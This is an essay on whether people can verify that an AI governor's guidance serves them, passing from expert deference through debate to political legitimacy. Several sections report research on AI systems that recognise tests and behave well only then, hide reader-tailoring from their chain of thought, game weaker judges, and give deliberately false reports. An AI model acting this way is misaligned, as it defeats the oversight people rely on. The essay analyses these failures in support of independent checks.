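Credentials are a form of agreement too, because examiners check that a candidate has learned the methods and facts they accept themselves. If the governor trained its examiners, their certificate adds little to the governor's own word. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, note that a machine's outputs can also gain authority through delegation and an organisation's rules. A clinic that ordered its doctors to follow the governor's guidance would make that guidance look more authoritative without providing any evidence that it was right.

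Interests are often easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Shaping may damage this source the least of the five, since reading an owner's name in a land registry takes little judgement. But a bias that affects a whole field is harder to detect. If employers paid for every available governor, comparing the governors would not reveal the bias they shared.

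Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence about an expert. Laypeople can use them even on questions they can't answer themselves, because some claims become easy to check later. In 2001, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether there is one. The resident can use this method if she writes down the governor's predictions with their dates, so that the governor can't quietly drop the bad ones. But the method doesn't work for the question of which life suits her, because the answer never becomes easy to check.

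Some philosophers doubt that experts deserve much deference. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices'. This is a reason to give track records more weight than credentials. But judging the question for oneself may be no better. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls that approach extremely unpromising, because experts' training gives them a significant edge.

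### Deferring to a better judge

Suppose the resident had good evidence that the governor was a better judge than she was. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that a person in this position should let the authority's belief replace her own reasons, instead of adding it to them. If she is more likely to be right by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself, weighing its view against her own will tend to make her less accurate.

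The arithmetic supports her up to a point. If the governor gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and the resident gets 70, and their mistakes are unrelated, they should disagree on about 34. The governor will be right on about 27 of those. If she always defers, she gets 90 right. If she backs herself in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets about 80.

But she may not have to choose at random. She could overrule the governor only when she has unusually good evidence, such as when she can see that a bedroom is damp. If she does this five times and is right four times, she gets 93. Critics of Zagzebski's view therefore say that a person should treat an authority's word as very strong evidence while keeping her own reasons. Jennifer Lackey adds that someone who set those reasons aside would have no way left to recognise an expert who was exploiting her.

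The case for deference also depends on knowing the two scores. The resident could learn them for leases, but nobody has a list of correct answers about which life suits her. Even if the governor knew more than she did about laboratories, that would not show it was better at deciding how much her old ambition should count.

### Committing first and staying in practice

One proposed remedy for over-reliance on an AI system's advice is to make people decide before they see it. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people, along with two other designs that made people wait for the advice or ask for it. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing people the advice and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A governor tuned to win approval would therefore tend to drop those designs.

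Committing to an answer before seeing an AI's advice offers only limited protection. Everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiments did this, and many still changed correct answers. Confidence helped people whose first answer was correct, but Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI still persuaded about 60 per cent of those who were 90 per cent confident, compared with 82 per cent of those who were 50 per cent confident. A written first answer still leaves a record to compare with later, but the record is less useful if the governor had already shaped that answer.

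To commit first, the resident must also still be able to reach an answer alone. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before they started using it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors to the AI at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

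A similar loss would make deferring to the governor look wiser. If the resident's score on the 100 questions fell from 70 to 60 through lack of practice, the governor would be right in 86 per cent of their disagreements instead of 79. She would have a stronger reason to defer even though its advice had not improved. She would also be worse at spotting the cases where she should overrule it.

To prevent this, she could read every fourth lease on her own, write down her verdict before asking for the governor's, and have the housing lawyer score both. She would stay in practice and learn how often she and the governor were each right. This would take time, she would have to pay the lawyer, and she would sometimes reject a good flat that the governor would have told her to take.

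## What makes a check independent

The housing lawyer can usefully score the resident's leases because the governor never taught the lawyer what a bad clause looks like. If it had, the lawyer might approve the same bad leases as the resident. Such outside checks give us reason to doubt premise 1, that only a check relying on the resident's own judgement can make her certain that the guidance serves her.

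### Shared causes of error

A check is independent if its errors do not share a cause with the errors it is meant to catch. Suppose five friends review the governor's guidance, and each wrongly approves bad guidance 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes have unrelated causes, the probability that all five approve bad guidance is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about 0.03 per cent. Now suppose that all five read the same slanted job listings, which mislead them all together 15 per cent of the time. Each friend still has an overall error rate of 20 per cent, so she must go wrong on her own in about 5.9 per cent of the remaining cases. The probability that all five approve is now

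0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059⁵ ≈ 0.15

This is nearly 500 times higher, although no friend has become a worse judge. Testing the friends one at a time would not reveal the difference.

If each friend approves good guidance 90 per cent of the time, approval from all five has a likelihood ratio of about 1,800 when their errors are independent and about 4 when they share the listings. One friend's approval has a ratio of 4.5, so with shared listings the resident learns slightly less from five approvals than from one. Adding friends who use the same listings would not help much, because the ratio for unanimous approval can't exceed 1/0.15, or about 6.7.

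She should be more reassured if one of the five friends disagreed than if all had approved. If the listings mislead either all five or none, a single dissent shows that they misled none, so the other four approvals count almost in full.

A check must be informative as well as independent. A coin toss is independent of every error the governor makes, but it gives her no information about her flat. Friends can also agree without sharing a cause of error, as when all five can see that the bedroom is damp. A check can be independent of one error but not another. The lawyer may be a good check on the governor's advice about leases but a poor one on its advice about careers, having followed that advice for years.

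### Standards written down beforehand

Before accepting any guidance, a person could write down what she wants from the next three years and what would count as failure. The governor can't have caused any mistakes in what she wrote, because it hadn't yet influenced her.

The wording matters. Suppose the cook wrote that she wanted to see her friends twice a month, keep her blood pressure below a certain figure, and do work that used her talents. Three years later, a stranger with her diary and the readings from her monitor could score the first two. The cook now sees her friends only a few times a year, so by her own written standard the guidance has failed on friendship, however she feels about it today. Scoring the third goal requires someone to decide what her talents are, and the governor may have persuaded her that she has a gift for careful, repetitive work. If she had written "I cook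 for people" instead, the stranger could have scored that too.

She might also accept the score but reject the standard, saying she was naive to want so much company. She can't use the record to settle whether her past or present standard is right, but she can see exactly what has changed and ask why.

The governor should not help write the page, because it might suggest standards that its guidance is sure to meet. She should also leave a paper copy with someone else.

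A person can test the governor's picture of the world by making predictions. The cook could list five colleagues who planned to open restaurants, predict how many would still be in business in three years, and then walk past and count. If the governor's listings had led her to expect one and four were open, she would have some evidence that the listings were misleading, though five restaurants are too few to rule out luck.

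### Comparison groups and pauses

Cooks who ignored the governor may also have differed from the start, perhaps because they had more savings or more confidence. Random assignment deals with this. Suppose 2,000 cooks apply to use the governor, only 1,000 can have it, and the city chooses them by lottery. The two groups should be alike on average in savings, confidence and everything else, so a large difference between them three years later probably comes from the guidance.

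The resident would learn only the average effect. If guidance improved 600 lives by 10 points on some agreed scale and worsened 400 by 10 points, the average gain would be 2 points. The trial's result would favour the governor, but each of the 1,000 people would have had a 40 per cent chance of being worse off.

The governor's influence can affect such a trial through the choice of what to measure. If the researchers asked people how content they were, they would again be measuring approval that the governor may have shaped. They could count income, illness and visits to friends instead, but the governor might also have shaped the judgement of whoever chose that list. The governor could also affect people who don't use it. If it moved hundreds of cooks out of the city, wages would rise for those who stayed, and the comparison group would do better than it would have without the governor.

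Once nearly everyone follows the governor, the closest substitute is a randomised pause, in which a lottery selects some residents to manage without guidance for a while. However, the governor has already shaped their judgement, and they may be out of practice. In the invented figures below, the lawyer checks how many bad leases each group accepts out of those it is offered.

| Group | Bad leases accepted |
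|---|---|
| Still guided | 15% |
| First month of pause | 30% |
| Third month of pause | 20% |
| Sixth month of pause | 10% |

A one-month pause would make the residents look helpless without the governor, while a six-month pause would show that they did better alone once they had practised. An operator who wanted the governor to look good would therefore choose a short pause. Even a long pause might not restore ambitions the residents used to have.

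The resident can experiment on herself when the effects of the guidance come and go quickly. She could pick six of the next twelve months at random, follow the governor's sleep plan in those months, and go to bed when she liked in the others. Suppose she slept longer in each of the six guided months than in any of the rest. If the plan made no difference, only one of the 924 ways to choose six months out of twelve would have produced this result, so luck would be an unlikely explanation. She would learn how the plan affected her, not just the average person. But she can't test career guidance this way, because she can't switch careers from month to month.

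### Inspecting the system before it governs

Inspectors could also examine a governor before it had advised anyone, when it could not yet have shaped their judgement. They might give it the details of a thousand invented cooks, only some of them suited to laboratory work, and see whether it recommended laboratory work to all of them. This could expose the operator's governor much more directly than anything the resident could do afterwards.

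The method assumes that the system behaves the same way after the test as during it, but some current models show signs of recognising tests. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 open-weight models. On 11 of them, such signs appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of transcripts in every condition, but one model reached 14.1 per cent in one condition. An AI judge looked for these signs in the models' written reasoning, so it would have missed any recognition that a model didn't write down.

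Many tests can miss the same fault if the governor recognises them as tests. Suppose a governor slants 10 per cent of its advice. If it treats tests like ordinary requests, it has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of getting through 100 of them without a slanted answer. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that it recognises the whole set and behaves well throughout, its chance of passing them all is at least 5 per cent. Adding more tests of the same kind would not lower that minimum.

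Rost argues that even full access to a system may not be enough to oversee it if the system adjusts to its own evaluation. By contrast, the workings of COMPAS, the sentencing program, are a trade secret, so a court could improve oversight by forcing the company to publish them. Rost offers this argument as a hypothesis, based on his own ratings of six cases.

Inspectors might instead ask the system what it expects to happen. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the difficulty with this as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it has worked out. Suppose the governor's data imply that the cook's restaurant would do well. The governor's trainers reward it for correct answers to questions they can check. It could earn those rewards by reporting what its data imply, or by predicting what a careful person would conclude and saying that.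 As long as the trainers' conclusions are correct, both methods produce the same answers, so the rewards don't favour either. The answers differ only when people would be mistaken, as they might be about the restaurant.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and inspectors can read it. Gema and colleagues tested how fully this reasoning records when a model tailors its answer to the reader. They gave the models questions such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees, along with clues to the reader's views. Among answers that matched those views, the reasoning in all 15 models was less likely to mention a decision to suit the reader when the model had to infer the views from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated them. It was also less likely to mention such a decision when the clues came from a document retrieved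 by a tool than when they were in the user's own message. This second gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. A governor would probably get most of its information about the resident from raw records it had retrieved, which is where the reasoning was least informative.

Such reasoning may also be getting less useful to inspectors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released that September, was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's technical documentation calls this a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The evidence for the decrease comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra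 broke safety restrictions less often than Sol, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If those flags depended partly on reading Astra's reasoning, some of the drop could be because misbehaviour was harder to see. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

### Evaluators inside the companies

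A finished model may also be the wrong thing to inspect. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety risks, gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026): serious harm could begin while a company is still using the model internally, many risks depend on the company's procedures, and the model may recognise the tests. It therefore wants outside evaluators to work within the companies. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that these evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly on the results. The operator of an AI governor might claim, for example, that its own vacancies have no effect on the jobs the governor recommends.

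In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), by mid-October the company had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR will publish its results. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing significant business ties of this kind.

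In November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which staff the team speaks to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) both describe the programme as much more restrictive than the access OpenAI had promised, though Mowshowitz welcomes the work and the choice of assessors.

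Companies had some control over earlier outside assessments. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and then approved what non-public information it could disclose. Findings made under such terms can still be true, but if a company chooses whom the assessors interview, their evidence may leave out whatever the company has overlooked or would like to hide.

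Assessors can share errors with AI systems too. Researchers who investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had six days on site. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. If someone used a governor's own model to analyse its records, the analysis might miss what the governor missed.

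Most of this work also addresses a different question from the resident's. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The operator's governor could easily pass that test, because its developers intended it to fill vacancies at the laboratory. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review closer to her concern, which covers how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture deception and manipulation. Even a thorough inspection can become outdated, since an operator could retrain its governor a month later to win more approval.

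### Auditors and rival AI systems

After the governor takes charge, the resident can still consult an auditor who has never followed its guidance. The auditor could compare the governor's job listings with tax records to find out how cooks actually fare. The comparison would be much less useful if the governor maintained the tax records, or if the operator could end the auditor's contract.

Rival AI systems would be cheaper, and she could ask several. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much such a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, saying whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes, *n*, that *k* judges are worth:

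*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. It was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than about 2.6 votes. By the same formula, the five friends who read the same listings are worth 1.3 votes.

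Using better models may not improve a panel. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among those from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

Studies agree less about whether choosing different developers helps. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. Panels that mixed leading commercial models with open-weight ones provided the most independent information. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of AI judge tended to make the same mistakes. So if the resident consulted three governors from three companies, she might get little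 more than one independent opinion. A dominant governor could make this worse over time, because its rivals would learn partly from text written by people it had guided.

### Making AI systems argue

The resident could also have the rivals argue with each other. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method, called debate, in 2018 to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems defend opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. One system might tell the resident that cooks fare badly, and the other that the figures leave out restaurants run by experienced cooks. She could then check that point without studying the whole industry. The proposal rests on the hope that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

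A resident who only questions her own governor is using a weaker method called consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people deciding whether to accept an AI model's answer are often in this position. In experiments where the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than with debate. When the consultants were human, they caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

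In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the advantage weakens when the judge can read the text too. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from debaters finding the right passage. Another study from 2024 found smaller gains, or none, when nothing was hidden from the judge.

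In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 participants to test debate on people's existing beliefs. Each person chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development. Those in the debate groups then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which argued for opposite statements, and chose again. About half began with a false general belief about the topic.

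| Method | Correct before | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, judged alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then discussion among judges | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped, but people judging alone still ended up only slightly better than chance, which was 50%. They had also started lower than the group with one adviser, so they had more room to improve. Discussion brought no further improvement, and the best results came from combining judgements people had made separately.

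When AI judges discussed their answers in panels of seven copies of the same model, those who were outnumbered gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels with a mix of models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent.

Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to hold a false general belief before the debate. These judges are a crude version of a judge whom a governor has misled. When the judge was Claude Sonnet 4, debate lowered their accuracy from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it raised accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent, but the judges still chose the wrong answer about four times in five after reading a case for the right one. So the resident can't assume that a debate would undo what the governor has taught her.

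Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate may need a critic that is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and a judge that checks the critic's claims. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, where a critic could challenge a stronger model's answer before a weaker judge ruled on it. In the three pairs that met both conditions, debate lowered the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat its claims without checking them. With only five pairs, this explanation is tentative. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, so the resident might do well enough by asking a rival system for one objection and checking it carefully.

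Debate can also help during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on maths problems and used the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. The trained model increasingly won approval for wrong answers when there was no critic, but adding one kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without it, while a model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent. The researchers had to limit the length of the critiques because the critic otherwise won nearly every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long ones. They say such methods are most needed for problems that nobody can easily check, including trade-offs between values, but they chose maths because they could check the answers.

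### Can anyone prove "this serves you"?

Debate has a theoretical basis in interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a much more powerful prover. Suppose the governor says that two blood samples in the resident's laboratory are different, but they look identical to her. She tosses a coin out of the governor's sight to choose a sample, shows the governor that sample, and asks which one it is. She repeats this 20 times. If the governor can't tell the samples apart, its chance of being right every time is less than one in a million (1 in 2²⁰). So if it does get all 20 right, she can be almost certain that the samples differ, even though she can't see the difference.

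The test works because "these samples differ" means the same thing in every round and the governor can't see the coin flips. If it could see them, it could answer correctly every time, even if the samples were identical.

Irving and colleagues showed that debate can similarly help a judge settle questions they couldn't settle alone. With perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Elasky and colleagues explain that later theorists designed debates in which an honest debater needs only modest computing power and a dishonest one gains nothing from having vastly more. These results assume that the question has a definite answer and that the judge applies a fixed rule.

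The claim "this serves you" doesn't meet those conditions. If the governor persuades the resident during the conversation that regular hours matter more than ambition, it changes both what she means by the claim and the standard she judges it by. In the blood test, nothing the governor said could change which answer was right. Private randomness wouldn't help her either, because the answers to surprise questions wouldn't reveal which life is better for her.

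But some parts of the claim can be tested in this way. Suppose the governor says that its listings include every cook's job advertised last month. Once it has committed to a list, she can use dice to pick 20 advertisements from the newspapers and look for them on the list. If it had left out a fifth of the jobs, the chance of finding all 20 would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 per cent. If it had known in advance which 20 she would check, it could have included those and left out others.

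Premise 1 is therefore too strong if it covers every worthwhile check. Rolling dice and looking for a job on a list take some judgement, but probably none that the governor has shaped. The premise is much more plausible if it covers only checks on whether the guidance serves her overall, because someone has to decide how much each result counts. She could hand that decision to an auditor, but she would first have to choose one whose idea of a good life she trusted.

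## Consent produced by the power it approves

The residents' acceptance of the governor may not give it any authority if the governor produced that acceptance. If the resident gives up trying to find out whether the guidance serves her, the operator could tell her that this doesn't matter, because she and nearly everyone else in town accept the governor, and acceptance gives it the right to govern. Whether the governor has that right is a separate question from whether its guidance is good for her. A surgeon may know which operation would help a patient and still have no right to perform it without his consent, and the patient can consent to an operation that does him no good.

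### The critical theory principle

The philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, argues that the first task of politics is to secure order, safety, trust and the conditions for cooperation. A ruler who does this by terrorising people adds to the danger they needed protection from. A state that claims authority over people therefore owes each of them a justification beyond its power to hurt them. Williams calls this requirement the basic legitimation demand, and it arises when one party coerces another and claims that the other would be wrong to fight back. The Spartans made no such claim over the Helots, a people they enslaved and openly regarded as enemies, so Williams treats that relationship as warfare inside a state's borders.

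A state can't meet the demand just by pointing out that people accept its rule, because "people can be drilled by coercive power itself into accepting its exercise". Williams therefore adds the critical theory principle. Under this principle, acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. He thinks the principle is sound but admits that deciding what counts as "produced by" is hard.

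Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, notes that Williams allowed for a broad sense of coercion, which includes keeping people from hearing about other options. The operator's governor did that when it left the restaurant out of the resident's plans, though its guidance may not seem coercive because she can refuse much of it.

In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams describes how people could test their own beliefs. In his example, they believe that their social system is just because their instructors taught them so, and their trust in the instructors depends on accepting the system. They ask whether they can assess the instructors independently. If they discover that they accept the system only because of someone's power, Williams says, they have no reason to go on accepting it.

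The resident might believe that the governor should assign jobs because people choose badly without it. If she believes this only because of the governor's monthly comparisons, her acceptance fails the test. If she also remembers several colleagues who ruined themselves before the governor existed, she has another reason, though perhaps a weak one. Staying calm when she discovers that her belief rests only on the comparisons would not give her another reason, so her reaction doesn't affect the result.

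Raymond Geuss described a similar idea in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), his study of the Frankfurt School of social critics. A belief is "reflectively unacceptable" if the people who hold it would give it up after reflecting properly on it and on how they came to hold it. A critic who uses this test doesn't need outside moral standards, because people judge the belief by their own. Relying on people's own standards also makes the test weaker here. If the governor had convinced residents that whoever has the most data should decide, they could learn exactly where their trust in the governor came from and see no reason to give it up.

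Some critics say that Williams relies on unacknowledged moral claims. Hall (2015) rejects this charge in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*. Other critics object to the critical theory principle itself.

### Bad reasons without domination

Aytac argues that the principle is epistemic, since it rules out acceptance based on circular reasons. Williams wanted it to expose subtle coercion and so help distinguish political rule from domination. According to Aytac, it can't reliably do that, because people can have bad reasons for accepting a power that doesn't dominate them.

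In Aytac's example, a ruler discriminates against a group of outsiders, which gives the insiders a sense of shared identity with the ruler. They accept the ruler's authority only because of that feeling. Psychologists have found that people favour their own group even when the division between groups is minimal, so the example is plausible. The ruler's power caused the insiders' acceptance, so it doesn't count under the principle, but the ruler used that power on the outsiders. Aytac compares the insiders to a woman who hears that the police have arrested a violent man and becomes careless about walking home at night. The police have influenced her, and she now holds an unwarranted belief, but they haven't coerced her.

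Aytac argues that domination requires an imbalance, in which the dominated lack something that the dominant have. Even if the ruler has deprived the insiders of an unbiased view, there is no such imbalance if the ruler shares their bias. Aytac therefore revises the principle so that acceptance of a power fails to count if both the power alone created that acceptance and someone exercised the power, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept it.

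Under the revised principle, the resident's acceptance of the operator's governor would still not count, because the governor kept information from her. This would hold even if the operator's managers had come to believe the slanted listings too, since they would still be exercising power over her. But a laboratory manager who never used the governor might see it give cooks the worst flats, begin to think of technicians as the better sort of people, and approve of the governor for that reason. The revised principle would no longer discount his approval.

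Aytac is right that the manager has a bad reason for approving but isn't dominated. Yet this does little to make his approval count in the governor's favour. His approval gives no reason to think the governor deserves its authority, and it can't justify that authority to the cooks. Aytac accepts that a state of this kind might be only partly legitimate. So the revised principle is better for deciding whom a governor dominates, while the original is better for deciding whose approval is worth citing.

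### The power loop

Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, raises a problem with applying the principle. He describes a power loop, in which an authority exercises its power over people by trying to justify itself to them. The justification then raises the question it was supposed to settle. A governor's message explaining why residents should trust it does this, unlike most proofs of theorems. Newey concludes only that people inside the loop can always ask whether such a justification has succeeded, not that every one fails.

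States do this on a large scale through schools. They decide what children learn and when, and they make attendance compulsory. If that were enough to invalidate what people accept, hardly any state would be legitimate. Newey points out that forcing pupils to learn Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, doesn't make the law or their acceptance of it invalid.

He also doubts that the test has a definite answer. As he understands it, the test is whether people would accept the regime if they were not subject to its force. A citizen whom the state indoctrinated as a child might have rejected the state without the indoctrination, or she might have come to accept it anyway, depending on what else had happened to her. Similarly, without the governor, the resident might have learned about careers from her mother, a trade union or a rival company, and each could have left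 her with a different opinion. Newey thinks people usually settle such questions according to their existing politics.

The test in *Truth and Truthfulness* partly avoids this problem. It depends on the reasons the resident has left once she learns how she came to accept the governor, so nobody has to work out what she would have believed if her life had gone differently. The test also works for Newey's example. A pupil forced to learn Boyle's law can later check it by squeezing air in a syringe and measuring the pressure, and one who has learned to respect the constitution can read its opponents and compare her country with others. Schooling is a serious problem for the principle only when it leaves people with no other reasons, as it does in some states.

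Those states may also have partial legitimacy. Williams says that legitimacy comes in degrees, so a state that teaches loyalty but permits criticism can be more legitimate than one that bans criticism. Newey's worry about who decides which reasons are independent of the governor still remains. If the governor decides, the test of its legitimacy still depends on the governor.

### What a governor would have to do

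The principle might be workable if a resident's acceptance counted only to the extent that she had reasons for it which the governor did not supply and which she could discover to be bad. The governor would then have to tell her how it chose what she saw and who benefited from the choice, and let its critics reach her. Williams defends free speech partly because citizens need to know whether the state's justification is acceptable. He expected that information from outside would weaken regimes that rest on myths and force them into more open coercion. A governor that filtered this information could maintain the myth without open coercion.

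The governor would also owe a justification to each person it governs, including those who do badly under it. If a cook lost her restaurant because of the governor, telling her that technicians are happy would not be enough.

A town could apply the test to many people at once. Suppose officials independent of the operator choose 1,000 residents by lottery. They give half of them a full account of how the governor selects job listings, with the best arguments for and against it, and then ask all 1,000 whether they accept its authority. In the invented figures below, approval of housing advice holds up among the residents given the account, but approval of career advice does not.

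| Type of guidance | Accept without the account | Accept after the account |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 88% | 84% |
| Careers | 90% | 51% |

The operator could no longer cite the 90 per cent as a mandate on careers. But a fall in the figure might mean only that the account was alarming, and a steady figure might mean that the governor had prepared people for it. Someone would have to ask residents for their reasons and examine them. Even then, the survey would show only how well residents' acceptance held up after what they had learned, not whether the governor deserved it.

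### Rule by the more competent

If nobody can be certain that guidance serves people, one response is to judge the governor by its results instead of by their approval. This is the case for guardianship, or rule by those who know best, and Plato made it for rule by philosophers. An AI governor might seem better qualified than any philosopher. If its health guidance prevented a third of strokes, giving residents the power to overrule it could lead to more deaths.

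Robert Dahl criticised guardianship in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), and disputed its supporters' frequent comparison with sensible people obeying their doctors. A patient who follows a doctor's advice keeps the final say, and can refuse treatment or find another doctor. Governing also requires judgements about what to aim for. Knowing how to prevent strokes doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much pleasure or ambition a person should give up to avoid one. Dahl also argued that guardians would need to be good as well as knowledgeable, and to stay good once they had power. He warned against comparing an ideal set of guardians with democracy as it actually is.

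A supporter could reply that an AI governor might one day be better than people at moral judgement too. But residents would need a way to recognise this, and they disagree about what good moral judgement is. Judging guidance by its results is useful when the guidance is about strokes, but much less so when it is about careers.

### Authority that people can challenge

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life arbitrarily, even if they never do. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because he depends on the master's goodwill. By this standard, even a governor whose guidance serves the resident dominates her if she has no way to control it.

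The main advantage of this view is that she can apply it without knowing which governor she has. She can find out whether anyone has ever won an appeal against an assigned flat, even if she never learns whether the laboratory was better for her than the restaurant.

Rost applies Pettit's idea to AI systems by asking whether the people they affect can challenge, review and override their decisions. He rates algorithmic sentencing in American state courts as "strained" on this point. Defendants can't inspect the program or dispute the data it uses, and they can challenge its use only through a general appeal. Rost thinks ordinary law could fix this by giving them specific rights to contest its use.

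Across his six cases, people's ability to contest decisions was strained more consistently than overseers' ability to correct or halt a system. He suggests that contesting a decision depends more on understanding the reasoning behind it, whereas overseers can intervene from outside. A town might therefore be able to switch off a governor that no resident could out-argue, though shutting it down would be a crude way to fix one cook's bad job assignment.

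John Danaher uses the word algocracy for government organised around algorithms. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argues that such systems can undermine the legitimacy of public decisions, even good ones, by leaving people less able to understand and take part in them. He concludes that neither resisting these systems nor accommodating them is likely to work without sacrificing other things people value.

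Contestability is also weaker under a governor that shapes people, because an appeals office is useless to residents who no longer think of anything to appeal against. A year without complaints could mean that the governor made no serious mistakes, or that nobody recognised the ones it made.

### Keeping to what people can check

A third view would let a governor guide people only where they can check the outcomes. The governor could run the buses and advise on repairs, but not on careers. This avoids the hardest questions, but the cook might have benefited from good career advice, and employers and advertisers would still influence her. The boundary is also hard to draw. She can check a flat's rent and look for damp, but her choice of flat also affects which friends she sees.

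Economists have studied the related question of how much to rely on an AI system that may be working against its users. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a designer who has to decide which patients to treat. Treating someone who needs it scores 1, treating someone who doesn't scores −1, and treating nobody scores 0. The designer knows that 40 of every 100 patients need treatment, but not which ones. An AI system receives one more fact about each patient, which divides every 100 patients into groups of 40 and 60, and reports how that fact relates to the need for treatment.

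Suppose the 40 patients in the smaller group are exactly the ones who need treatment. An honest system would report this, but a hostile one could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the 60 patients in the larger group do. Two thirds of 60 is also 40, so the false report is consistent with everything the designer knows.

| Advice | Patients treated | Score per 100 patients |
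|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 0 |
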